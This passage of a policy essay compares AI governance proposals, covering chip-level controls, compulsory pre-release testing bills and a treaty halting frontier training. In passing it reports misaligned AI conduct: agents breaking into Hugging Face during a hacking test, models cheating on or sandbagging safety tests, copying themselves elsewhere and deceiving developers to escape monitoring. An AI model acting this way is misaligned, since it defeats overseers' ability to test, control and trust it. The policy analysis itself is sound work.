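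To reduce the risk of losing control of AI, developers could use signed records to prove which tests they had run, at what stage of training and with what results. A company that knows its rivals are testing properly is under less pressure to skip its own tests. If a model tried to cheat on its safety tests and its developer warned other countries, they might suspect a trick to slow them down. The records would help show that the incident was real.

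Governments could also require developers to use a certain amount of computation to supervise each model they deploy. Developers would choose their own methods, but none could gain an advantage by using less. A rule like this might have helped at OpenAI in July, when the company's monitoring software did not cover the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The rule would have had to apply to internal tests as well as products, and someone would have had to act on the alert. The chips alone would probably not have detected anything wrong, because the hardware could not distinguish the commands that the agents sent to Hugging Face from ordinary model outputs.

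Finally, the devices could prevent model weights from moving to chips outside the system. This would protect against a careless company running the model without supervision and against a criminal trying to remove its safeguards. Of all the functions in the proposal, this one can most plausibly be said to address both misalignment and misuse.

The measures aimed specifically at misuse control who can use a chip and what they can run on it:

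- **Location checks.** A trusted server sends a signal to the chip and measures how long the reply takes. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby. The result is usually accurate only to the level of a country. A chip could also stop working if it couldn't show that it was in a permitted place.
- **Operating licences.** A chip would need a new licence from time to time to keep working, and an authority could refuse to renew it if criminals got hold of the chip. Letting a licence expire is more reliable than sending a command to switch off, because the owner could block the command.
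- **Approved models only.** Some chips might run only particular models with their safeguards in place, or might need special permission for large training runs.

Location checks are the closest of these to becoming law. *Tracking AI Chips*, from Georgetown University's CSET, describes them as a key proposal for enforcing American export controls. In November 2026 Congress was considering the Chip Security Act as part of its annual defence bill. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the version a House committee passed in March would let the Commerce Department choose between location signals and other methods, such as periodic inspections. The Act would cover only whether exported chips have ended up in forbidden places, not what their owners do with them.

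The chip industry's trade association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia representatives privately told Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, that the company could do the tracking. Foster said they never put this in writing.

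### Why a chip cannot recognise malice

Aarne and Petrie write that flexHEG "cannot be a silver bullet" against malicious use. They give the example of a person who asks a model to find security flaws in a program, either to fix them or to exploit them. The model may do exactly the same calculations in both cases, and the chip can't observe what the person does with the answer.

This is a serious limitation because searching for flaws is what ARTEX and similar programs do. A rule that blocked all such searches would stop defenders from finding the flaws first. Aarne and Petrie consider having a trusted organisation give the chip context, for example by confirming that a user owns the system being searched. But that organisation would then have the power to decide what each person could do with their own computers.

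Dangerous work is hardest to recognise when it involves general skills such as hacking, where attackers and defenders work with the same material, and easier when the material itself reveals the danger. Aarne and Petrie suggest that relatively simple software on the guarantee processor might detect and block certain kinds of risky biological data. Similar devices in machines that make DNA could refuse orders for sequences from extremely dangerous pathogens.

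Another way to avoid the problem is to allow only approved models. The chip then only has to make sure that the model's safeguards are on, and doesn't have to judge the request. This is useful because removing safeguards is one of the main ways to misuse a model whose weights are available. But the safeguards then have to distinguish attackers from defenders, often with little more information about the user than the chip has.

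### Why a chip cannot yet recognise safety

Misalignment, unlike malice, is a property of the model, so a device that can examine the model might in principle detect it. But turning this into a rule requires defining safety precisely and writing an automated test that a dishonest developer can't fool, which nobody knows how to do yet.

Aarne and Petrie mention some approaches that could eventually work, including general tests for deception and ways to detect from a model's internal workings when it believes that something it says is false. Another is to prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability, such as copying itself to other computers and continuing to run there. But a developer could train a model to do badly on a test for such an ability, and Petrie and colleagues call preventing this "a very difficult open problem".

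Developers could instead let human inspectors examine their detailed records in a secure room. The inspectors could use judgement, but they would also see some of the secrets that the device was supposed to protect. Rival governments might be no more willing to accept this than ordinary inspections.

The device could measure the size of a training run with some confidence, and some people would be content with that. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button" that would use similar chip controls to stop all training above a certain amount of computation. They prefer this to a limit based on tests, because tests can't reveal dangers nobody has thought of.

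A developer could evade even a limit on size by training several smaller networks separately and combining them into a larger system. The chips would have no simple way to detect that the networks belonged together. Petrie and colleagues expect such systems to perform worse than a single large network, so they suggest setting the limit lower to compensate.

For now, a flexHEG rule against loss of control would mostly be a rule about size, much like the training computation thresholds in the plans for a single international project. The rule could become much better if researchers found a reliable test of safety. Such a discovery would help less with misuse, because even a perfect understanding of the model wouldn't reveal what the user was planning.

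### Consumer chips and open-weight models

Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt consumer chips, such as the graphics cards in gaming computers. They note that Nvidia's best gaming cards are not dramatically less powerful for AI than its best data-centre chips, and may offer better value for money. But they doubt anyone could train a frontier model on a large number of home computers, and they think inspectors or intelligence agencies would quickly notice a company or government that collected enough gaming cards to try.

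This argument is good for frontier training but much weaker for misuse, since a criminal who wants to run or modify an existing model needs far fewer chips. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge this, but reply that small users would be "unlikely to be able to access the weights of powerful models" because the device would keep those weights on approved chips.

The reply fails for open-weight models. Their weights are already public, so devices can no longer protect them, and an ARTEX user could run such a model on hardware that the regime deliberately leaves unregulated.

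Governments could prevent the problem from growing by requiring flexHEG chips to block the release of weights from any model above a certain size. In effect, this would ban new open-weight models above that size. Some people may find that acceptable, but it is a major policy in its own right, and the case for exempting consumer chips implicitly depends on it. Like MAGIC's training limit, it would not affect existing weights or smaller models.

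Adding the device to new gaming cards wouldn't help much either. Aarne and Petrie say that recalling the cards people already own would probably be impractical, so if small amounts of computation turned out to be very dangerous, the world would have to rely on police and intelligence agencies with their own AI tools. Older data-centre chips present a similar problem for some years. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that they would keep running with few or no guarantees, and treats flexHEG as one of several layers of protection.

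Aarne and Petrie don't expect to keep every dangerous capability out of reach. They think governing the frontier as it moves will probably be enough, because whoever has the most computation can use better models to build defences against weaker ones. This is a frontier target in Toner's sense, and it leads to much the same conclusion about misuse.

### Whether governments would keep the agreement

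A government that had agreed to these rules might still be tempted to break them and race ahead. In an appendix, Aarne and Petrie use a simple model of two rival states to work out when a state would gain from cheating.

They give a value of 1 to keeping the agreement, which preserves the existing balance of power. Winning an AI race is worth more, say 1.5. Losing the race is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe that harms both sides. Suppose that a race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, and let *p* be the probability that the state that cheats first will win if there is no catastrophe. The expected value of cheating is then:

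1.5 × 0.9 × *p* = 1.35*p*

Cheating is worthwhile only if this is greater than 1, so *p* has to be above about 0.74. If the devices revealed cheating quickly, the other side could respond before it fell far behind, and the cheater's chance of winning might be only 60%. Cheating would then be worth 0.81, so a rational government would keep the agreement.

The result depends heavily on how much governments want to win. If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, cheating is worthwhile whenever the cheater's chance of winning is above about 56%. Aarne and Petrie also admit that it is unrealistic to assume that losing to a rival is as bad as being destroyed by AI. A government that would much rather lose to a rival than be destroyed by AI has less to fear from a race, so it has more reason to cheat.

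Based on their model, Aarne and Petrie think that a verification agreement would probably be more stable than enforcement through the chips. Enforcement seems more dependable because a government can't simply decide to ignore it. But if one country secretly found a way to disable the restrictions on its own chips, its rivals would remain bound by theirs and could fall far behind. With verification alone, they could respond as soon as they detected the cheating. However, a verification agreement could also collapse more suddenly, since everyone would still have unrestricted chips.

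This makes it harder to cover both dangers with one agreement. Governments are more likely to keep the version that does less against malicious users, who are not among the players in the model. Aarne and Petrie also assume that the major risks disappear as long as both states cooperate. If open-weight models and consumer chips left a 5% chance of catastrophe, cooperation would be worth only 0.95, and cheating would become the better choice when *p* reached about 0.70 instead of 0.74. The change is small, but it means that failing to control misuse could also weaken an agreement about accidents.

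### The cases it leaves open

The device could act during training and internal deployment, so it could help with a careful developer's accidents before release (case 1). It could show that the required tests and supervision had taken place, but not that they were good enough.

If a model passed its tests but did harm after release (case 2), an authority might be able to stop it by changing the rules or refusing to renew licences. But Petrie and colleagues, like Dalrymple, also suggest giving other countries access to a model that nobody can revoke, so that they don't have to depend on its developer. That access would continue even if the model turned out to be dangerous, and Petrie and colleagues recognise that permanent approval is risky for this reason.

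The small group in case 3 would find it harder to misuse new models that stayed on approved chips, but could still run open-weight models on consumer hardware. This is the largest gap in the proposal's protection against misuse.

A state that stole encrypted weights (case 4) couldn't use them without an approved chip. But breaking into a single device might be enough to get an unencrypted copy, so the protection depends on how well the enclosure resists tampering.

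Enforcing the rules on all new data-centre chips would make it hard for a careless developer outside the regime (case 5) to train a large model. It wouldn't stop a developer who had enough older chips, or whose government made chips without the device.

For misuse by those who run the regime (case 6), the choice between verification and enforcement matters most. Verification gives governments little power they don't already have. With enforcement, whoever controls the licences and updates could shut down other people's chips.

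## Compulsory testing before release, with secured model weights

Compulsory testing requires much less of governments than a monopoly on AGI or new devices on every chip. Companies would still compete to build frontier models, but the law would require them to test their most capable models for dangerous abilities and behaviour before release, and to protect the weights from theft. One country can impose this on the companies within its jurisdiction. Most of the detailed proposals are American, and in 2026 several came from companies that would be subject to the rules.

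### Why testing and security go together

A safety test examines a model as its developer means to run it, with safeguards on and staff watching for abuse. Someone who steals the weights can run the model unmonitored and retrain it to remove the safeguards, so the test result is then weak evidence that the model is safe. Anthropic (2026) warns in its *Advanced AI Framework* that a model fit for release stops being safe once someone can steal it or secretly copy it.

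Securing the weights without testing the model doesn't work either. A company could guard its weights perfectly and still sell the public access to a model that helps people make biological weapons. It could also publish the weights itself, which would make securing them pointless.

Good security may help with misalignment too. Controls that stop an employee from leaving with the weights would also make it harder for a misaligned model to copy itself to another computer.

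Testing can make security harder, though. Outside testers may need a version of the model with its safeguards weakened or removed, to find out what it could do for someone who bypassed them. Anthropic therefore wants testers to protect these versions in proportion to the harm their theft could cause. The tests also need to be contained. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test of their hacking ability at the time.

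### One model's route to release

Suppose a company is training a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. No single law or bill describes every stage in detail, so this example combines European law, Anthropic's framework and the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives.

The company first has to tell the authorities. Under the European Union's AI Act, it must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company with large enough revenue and AI spending would have to register with the US Commerce Department before developing or running a frontier model, by filing a statement naming its main owners and a contact person.

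Anthropic's framework covers four risks: biological weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen or hasten the other three. The company runs its own tests and writes a report on its findings, the protections it has added and the risk that remains. An outside evaluator then gets access to the company's most capable models and the unredacted report, and can question staff. The evaluator publishes a review stating whether it agrees with the company's conclusions.

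A government agency then decides whether to intervene. Anthropic suggests four grounds for doing so:

- The company didn't complete or publish the required reports.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The company or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

The agency could fine the company, forbid it to deploy further models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. Anthropic offers an optional safeguard against abuse of this power, under which the agency could act only on these grounds and never on its own assessment of the risk. That would make it harder for officials to punish a company they disliked, but it would also leave the agency unable to act if a well-qualified evaluator got the answer wrong.

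If nobody intervenes, the company releases the model with a system card, which describes the tests, the results and the model's known limits. It runs a security programme to protect the weights from its own staff and partners as well as outside attackers, and regularly hires people to try to break in.

Oversight would continue after release. Anthropic's proposal would require a new risk report at least every six months. Under the FRONTIER Act, an AI company would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, such as stolen weights, loss of control or a model that deceived its developer to escape monitoring. If the incident put lives in immediate danger, the company would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

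The Secretary of Commerce could then issue an emergency order suspending the model. A provisional order would last up to 45 days in most cases, and a final one 90 days, with renewals if the Secretary again found imminent danger. The order could stop further development and internal use as well as sales. By default, it would also apply to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs. Anyone who deliberately violated the order could go to prison for up to ten years.

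### How the proposals differ

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy and bar developers from releasing the largest models unless they take part.

In June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law, which Khan (2026) analyses clause by clause in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Eight days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed certification like that for aircraft. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that the government should block or reverse the release of models that fail to meet high safety standards. In July, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body, and Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing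 to members of Congress.

The table sets five of these side by side.

| Proposal | Who tests | Are misuse and loss of control both covered? | Can anyone block release? | Internal deployment | Weight security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, September 2025 | Department of Energy | Yes | A developer that refuses testing may not release; the bill sets no pass mark | The ban applies only to release outside the company | No separate duty |
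| OpenAI's blueprint, June 2026 | The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with certified private assessors for periodic reviews | Yes | No; CAISI recommends changes and the developer decides | Periodic reviews | Yes, for unreleased weights |
| Amodei's certification, June 2026 | A government agency or private bodies that it authorises | Yes | Yes, the government can, in light of the test | Anthropic's accompanying framework requires reports on riskier internal models | Yes |
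| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Private verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department | Yes | The verifier can't; the Secretary of Commerce can in an emergency | Yes | Yes, for weights that are not public |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | Private evaluators who register with the Commerce Department | Yes | The evaluator can't; the Commerce Department must ask a federal court | Provisions on containment failures and automated AI research | Yes |

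All five cover both dangers, at least on paper. They differ most over what happens when a tester finds something wrong.

OpenAI proposes that CAISI, a small body within the Commerce Department, test the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend changes, but a developer that disagreed could release the model anyway if it published CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan objects that this "inverts the usual precautionary logic", since the model is released when the government is too busy to examine it. A short extension would be a better default. Khan does see the appeal of OpenAI's approach, which prevents any single official from acting as a censor.

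The FRONTIER Act has an emergency brake, but it doesn't really require testing before release. The licensed verifier judges whether the developer's safety policies, governance and monitoring are good enough, and reports at least every six months. The developer must publish its own risk assessment when it releases a new model, but it doesn't have to wait for the verifier's report, so it could train and release a model between two reports without an outsider having examined it. The government could order an extra assessment at any time, but someone would first have to suspect that one was needed.

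The Act's definition of adequate protection also requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the likelihood and size of both. This is unusual, since aircraft inspectors, for example, do not normally have to estimate a flight's benefits. A verifier might have to weigh possible medical advances against a small chance of mass death, and two honest verifiers could easily disagree.

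Amodei's plan comes closest to a compulsory test with a power to stop the release. Anthropic's framework, published alongside the essay, is more tentative and gives policymakers several options, including requiring the agency to go to court. The October draft uses a demanding version of that option. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

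Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, writes that in court the Commerce Department would face a judge who decides every question without deferring to the department or to the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model alone.

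The draft would let evaluators certify themselves and let developers pay them as long as payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, expects evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. Anthropic itself had identified this problem in June, when it suggested that the government rate evaluators and assign the better ones to developers at random. Hashim does consider the draft's security rules better than those in the FRONTIER Act.

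Anthropic soon said it would change the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft did not include everything the company wanted in law (statement in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Mowshowitz was unpersuaded, arguing that Congress learns what a company would accept from the drafts it circulates.

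Most of these plans give little separate attention to open-weight models. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill counts publishing the weights as a release, and the FRONTIER Act treats it as a change that may require a new risk assessment. Either rule could make a developer reconsider before publishing the weights, but would help little afterwards. Khan notes that incident reporting depends on the developer being able to see how people use its model, which it can no longer do once they have the weights.

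### Where the bills stand

None of these bills has become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on 23 July and lists it as pending before the Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but that none had reached the House floor by 17 September.

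FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the FRONTIER Act grew out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, which also covered subjects such as workforce training and AI literacy. In the Senate, Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were drafting a rival bill in September, and Semafor thought it was the only one with a real chance of passing before 2027. Cruz said the bill would address catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. If the final text fits that description, the law will mainly cover misuse.

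The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse. The sponsors can reintroduce their bills, but they will have to start over.

### What is already in force

In early June 2026, an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" in which American developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement.

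Within two weeks, on 12 June, the Commerce Department nevertheless used export controls, which normally restrict the transfer of sensitive technology abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, which Lawfare published in October 2026, calls the result a licensing system in practice.

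This shows that a government can take a model off the market without a treaty or even a new law. But a developer that wants to comply needs to know what the government is looking for. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

The FRONTIER Act would probably rule out a repeat of the June episode. It would make emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The government would have to give written reasons, and the developer could challenge a final order in court. Hashim thinks Anthropic had similar worries about arbitrary treatment when it wrote its own, much more restrictive draft.

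American states have concentrated on disclosure. California's law, as described in eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report on powerful new models before releasing them and tell the state about critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours in urgent cases. New York and Illinois have passed laws with many of the same elements. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that stricter state bills failed to gain support, while modest ones that resembled what companies were already doing became law.

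The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to reduce the risks they find. The Act presumes systemic risk in models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Developers must also report serious incidents and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers do not need the Commission's approval to release a model, but the Commission can order them to restrict or withdraw a dangerous one.

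The American federal proposals would replace some of the state laws. Supporters of a single national standard want to spare companies from following fifty different sets of state rules. Khan worries that Congress could cancel the state laws at once while the federal tests took years to develop. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed but judged it worse than nothing as written, because it would override so many state laws. ARI, an advocacy group, proposes in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that Congress override state law only after creating a strong federal regime, and only on the subjects that regime covers.

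Anthropic took almost the same position as ARI in its June framework. The company's October draft would have overridden state laws in return for a regime that did not license evaluators and gave the Commerce Department no way to set standards for them. That seems not to have met the company's own conditions.

### The case for starting here

A country can require tests without persuading its rivals to do the same. This is a major advantage over a single international project, which would need the United States and China to agree on far more than they ever have about AI. A country can also start testing without waiting years for manufacturers to redesign chips and replace old ones.

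Developers already do much of this work voluntarily. OpenAI's blueprint points out that frontier developers have made voluntary commitments to the White House and work with CAISI to test models before release, and Khan notes that the major laboratories have published safety frameworks. A law could keep companies from dropping these practices under commercial pressure and ensure that new competitors adopt them. It would also ease the competitive pressure to skip tests.

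Few developers would have to comply with the strictest rules. Khan counts roughly five frontier laboratories in the United States. The FRONTIER Act's regular outside assessments would apply only to companies that had earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years. Supporters quoted by Rep. Obernolte's office expect this to leave smaller companies free to build products without unnecessary paperwork.

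Amodei gives a reason not to demand more yet: in Anthropic's experience with its own voluntary rules, fixed lists of requirements for future models tend to go wrong. Requirements that turn out to matter little can take up 95% of the effort, while the list omits some of the biggest dangers. Congress can't rewrite a law as easily or quickly as a company can rewrite its own policy. Amodei still expects that stricter measures may become necessary, perhaps soon, if the most powerful systems come to resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft.

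Some of these advantages are smaller than they look. OpenAI would make tests compulsory only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write rules for verifiers, and the largest developers would have up to a year after the first licence to hire one. If Congress passed the Act in January 2027 and the department licensed a verifier as soon as its rules were due, developers could wait until the middle of 2028 to hire one, and the first report might not arrive until the end of that year.

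### Developers the tests would miss

Compulsory testing works on a dangerous model only if the law covers its developer and the developer gives testers what they need. Using company size to decide who must comply is convenient, but it can exempt developers of dangerous models.

The FRONTIER Act requires a safety framework, an annual audit and security for weights only from developers that have both earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. A new company could therefore raise $2 billion, spend it all on one model and sell nothing, and it would have no duty to write a safety plan or guard its weights. It would still have to report incidents, and the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order against it. A company with no products and a lot of investors' money might take risks to catch up. Anthropic's framework avoids this problem by covering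 companies that exceed either a revenue or a spending threshold.

The computation threshold may become a bigger problem. The Act applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and the Commerce Department could raise that number by regulation but not lower it. Toner argues that a given capability takes less computation to reach once somebody has reached it. A model trained below the threshold in 2029 could therefore be as dangerous as one that the Act covers today, and Congress would have to pass another law to cover it. Anthropic expects the computation needed for dangerous models to fall and suggests that governments may eventually need a threshold based on capability.

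Compulsory testing and secured weights matter less for the people running ARTEX, who can choose a model that nobody had to test or one whose weights are already public.

A developer covered by the law may also cooperate poorly, for example by giving the verifier too little time, defining the scope of the assessment narrowly or withholding an awkward document. The FRONTIER Act would fine the largest developers up to $1 million a day for denying verifiers access, and would require the verifier to describe any limitation in its report. These measures are useful, but a company spending many billions on development could afford the maximum fine, about $365 million a year, and might choose to pay it if it thought a delay would cost more. Anthropic proposes fines that rise with a company's global revenue.

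### Whether testers can keep up

Testing requires people who understand frontier models, most of whom work for the companies that make them. Khan expects the cost of scarce experts and of classified computing facilities to limit CAISI more than computing power would. Running a model to test it costs little compared with training it, but the government can't match AI companies' salaries. Khan reads the draft Great American AI Act as providing about $100 million a year. Because of these costs, that money might buy less testing than it seems to.

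Private testers can pay more, but the developer usually pays them. To keep them honest, the FRONTIER Act would require them to be independent of the industry. It would also withdraw a verifier's licence if the models it approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had warned about the fault. The Act would protect licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which may be necessary to get anyone to take the job but removes a common reason to be careful. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that government auditors would report each year on whether the verifiers were really independent.

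Khan suggests that the government could do the testing itself, since there are only about five laboratories. This might be quicker than creating a private testing industry, and government testers could more easily use classified information about weapons. ARI too prefers to start with the government, but would gradually transfer work to approved private bodies if a healthy market develops. The case for private testers gets stronger as the number of models and internal deployments grows.

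More staff would help with misuse first. A tester can check whether a model finds flaws in software by giving it some software to examine. Loss of control is harder to test for, because the tester has to find out how a model will behave when it believes nobody is checking. Khan points out that the field has no agreed way to measure loss of control, or the point at which AI starts to improve itself. The proposals are therefore meant to cover both dangers, but only misuse has reasonably mature tests. An agency could employ hundreds of people and still not know what a good result on a loss-of-control test would look like.

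### Models from other countries

Testing laws can reach some foreign developers. The AI Act covers models that companies offer in the European Union, even if they developed them elsewhere, and the FRONTIER Act would apply to models that people use in American commerce. A Chinese company with customers in the United States might comply to keep those customers. But an American court can do little to a company that has no American business, and a hacker in a third country can still use a model that has not met US standards.

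If Finke is right that Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months, holding back an American model because it is too good at hacking would delay that capability by less than a year. The delay could be valuable if defenders used it to repair their software, but much less so if the government took no further action after blocking the release.

The same difficulty applies to accidents. American tests could stop an American company from releasing a misaligned system, but they could not stop a less careful company abroad from building one later. If testing slowed American companies a great deal, their government would come under pressure to relax the rules so that they could stay ahead.

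Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that coordinates its safety rules and denies advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to its adversaries. In its framework, Anthropic also asks governments to prepare for biological and cyber attacks "wherever the capability originates". Both ideas are sensible, but they weaken the claim that testing needs no international agreement. A country can start testing alone, but it will probably need other countries to cooperate before long.

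### What remains open in the six cases

This regime works best in the second case, in which a model passes its tests but does harm after release. Incident reports would reveal the problem, and the government could order the developer to withdraw the model. How well the regime handles the first case, an accident during internal deployment, depends on which version a country adopts. A check only at release would not have stopped the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. The FRONTIER Act does cover internal use. Under it, the largest developers would normally have to send the government a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, but the attack took only a few days.

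A small group (case 3) would find it harder to get dangerous help from the major companies' services, whose safeguards outsiders would have examined, but it could still turn to open-weight models, especially older ones. Security rules are the main protection against theft by a state (case 4). If they failed, the protection from testing would be lost too, because no regulator could recall the stolen copy.

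The regime barely constrains careless developers outside it (case 5) if they are abroad, and only partly constrains those at home that are small or train below the limit.

Misuse by those in charge (case 6) is a different kind of weak point. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so a verifier would not have to consider what officials might do with a model. Officials would also gain new power over AI companies. Amodei wants protection against political favouritism for this reason, but Anthropic's draft bill shows that such protection can easily make it harder to stop a dangerous model.

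## The opposing views: halt development, or treat misuse separately

A single project, devices on chips and compulsory testing would all let somebody keep building more capable AI, and all rely on limiting access to prevent misuse. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, thinks nobody should be building more capable AI yet. Other critics accept some control over frontier development but doubt that limits on access can prevent misuse for long, so they want governments to prepare for misuse instead.

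### A halt led by the United States and China

Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, published their draft treaty in 2025 and a shorter conference version in 2026. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence until researchers knew how to do it safely, which might take decades. Either country could veto the coalition's decisions.

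Their case rests on how little anyone understands about these systems. Developers don't write a model's goals into it, and nobody can say with confidence how it would act in a situation unlike its training. Companies have tried to stop current models from lying to users and cheating on tasks, but haven't fully succeeded. Aligning a superintelligence would be harder, and a failure could be permanent. Scher and colleagues write that "nobody knows how to align advanced AIs to human values," and they include regulators and international bodies. If they are right, a monopoly like MAGIC might only change who builds a misaligned system, and a compulsory test would have no reliable pass mark.

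The argument doesn't require disaster to be certain. Scher and colleagues note that many experts put the risk of extinction from AI at around 10%, and that governments take strict precautions against nuclear accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

The draft treaty would limit training as follows:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
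| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing, and developers may use only techniques on an approved list |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit computation instead. Their upper limit is the same as MAGIC's, except that no project could exceed it to build AGI.

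Inspectors can enforce these limits only if they know where the chips are. The proposal would bar anyone from keeping more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Even at their full theoretical speed, they would need two years to perform 10^24 operations, so a secret project would have to be very slow or large enough to find. Police and intelligence agencies would track down existing chips. Inspectors would at first need physical access to the chips, though Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant devices on them could later do some of the monitoring.

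The treaty would also ban research that makes general AI models more capable or that would undermine the inspections. This ban is probably its most controversial part. Without it, better algorithms would reduce the computing power needed for dangerous abilities, and the coalition would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues think would be wrong even if it were possible. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research, so governments could check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering.

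They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. It is also much harder to verify than a limit on chips, because a few people can work on an idea without special equipment. But without the restriction, the limits on training would gradually stop working.

Scher and colleagues estimate that a halt by the United States alone would gain only around six months. They don't think either government is worried enough to sign such a treaty today, so they also describe smaller steps towards it, starting with transparency and confidence-building.

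### How far a halt would reduce misuse

Scher and colleagues mainly want to prevent an AI takeover, but they say a halt would also be effective against misuse. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) rates the risk of misuse as "Low" under a halt and "High" if governments leave AI companies largely alone.

A halt would help prevent misuse of future models, since attackers can't steal or download a model that nobody has trained. Defenders would no longer face more capable attackers every few months, and could spend years repairing software and preparing for known biological threats.

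But Barnett and Scher rated a moratorium on both developing and deploying frontier systems. The draft treaty would let people keep using existing models, partly to preserve their benefits and partly to make the agreement easier to accept. A low rating for the stricter halt therefore doesn't show that the treaty would reduce misuse as much.

The small group in case 3 could still do a lot under the treaty. Sixteen H100s, which nobody would monitor, have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total. An open-weight model with 120 billion parameters needs about 240 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so the group could keep five copies in memory. At full speed, the chips could perform 10^22 operations in about a week, which is the most training the treaty allows without approval. The group could use that training to remove the model's safeguards.

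Scher and colleagues recognise the problem and say the world has to halt AI development before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe through ordinary use. Once such a model exists, governments would have to control who runs models (inference) as well as who trains them, and "controls on inference would require more invasive measures".

The treaty's value against misuse therefore depends heavily on when it starts. A halt in 2025 would have left the public with much weaker models than a halt in 2027 would. The ARTEX attacks show that people are already using existing models for serious crime, though not that these models can cause a catastrophe. The treaty would do little about such crime. The argument that it would prevent accidents is more convincing, since it would stop both careful and careless developers from training the systems that MIRI fears most.

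### Preparing for misuse

Toner draws a different conclusion from the same fall in costs, and calls the time between a capability's appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During this time, governments and companies know what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

Suppose a leading company's tests show that its newest model can help a novice attack a power grid. The company keeps the model private, but others will eventually offer a similar one. In the meantime, governments could warn grid operators, help them change their security practices and plan for recovery from a successful attack. Preparing for biological attacks could mean screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing vaccines that work against many related viruses and stockpiling protective equipment. Toner offers these as illustrations and leaves the recommendations to specialists.

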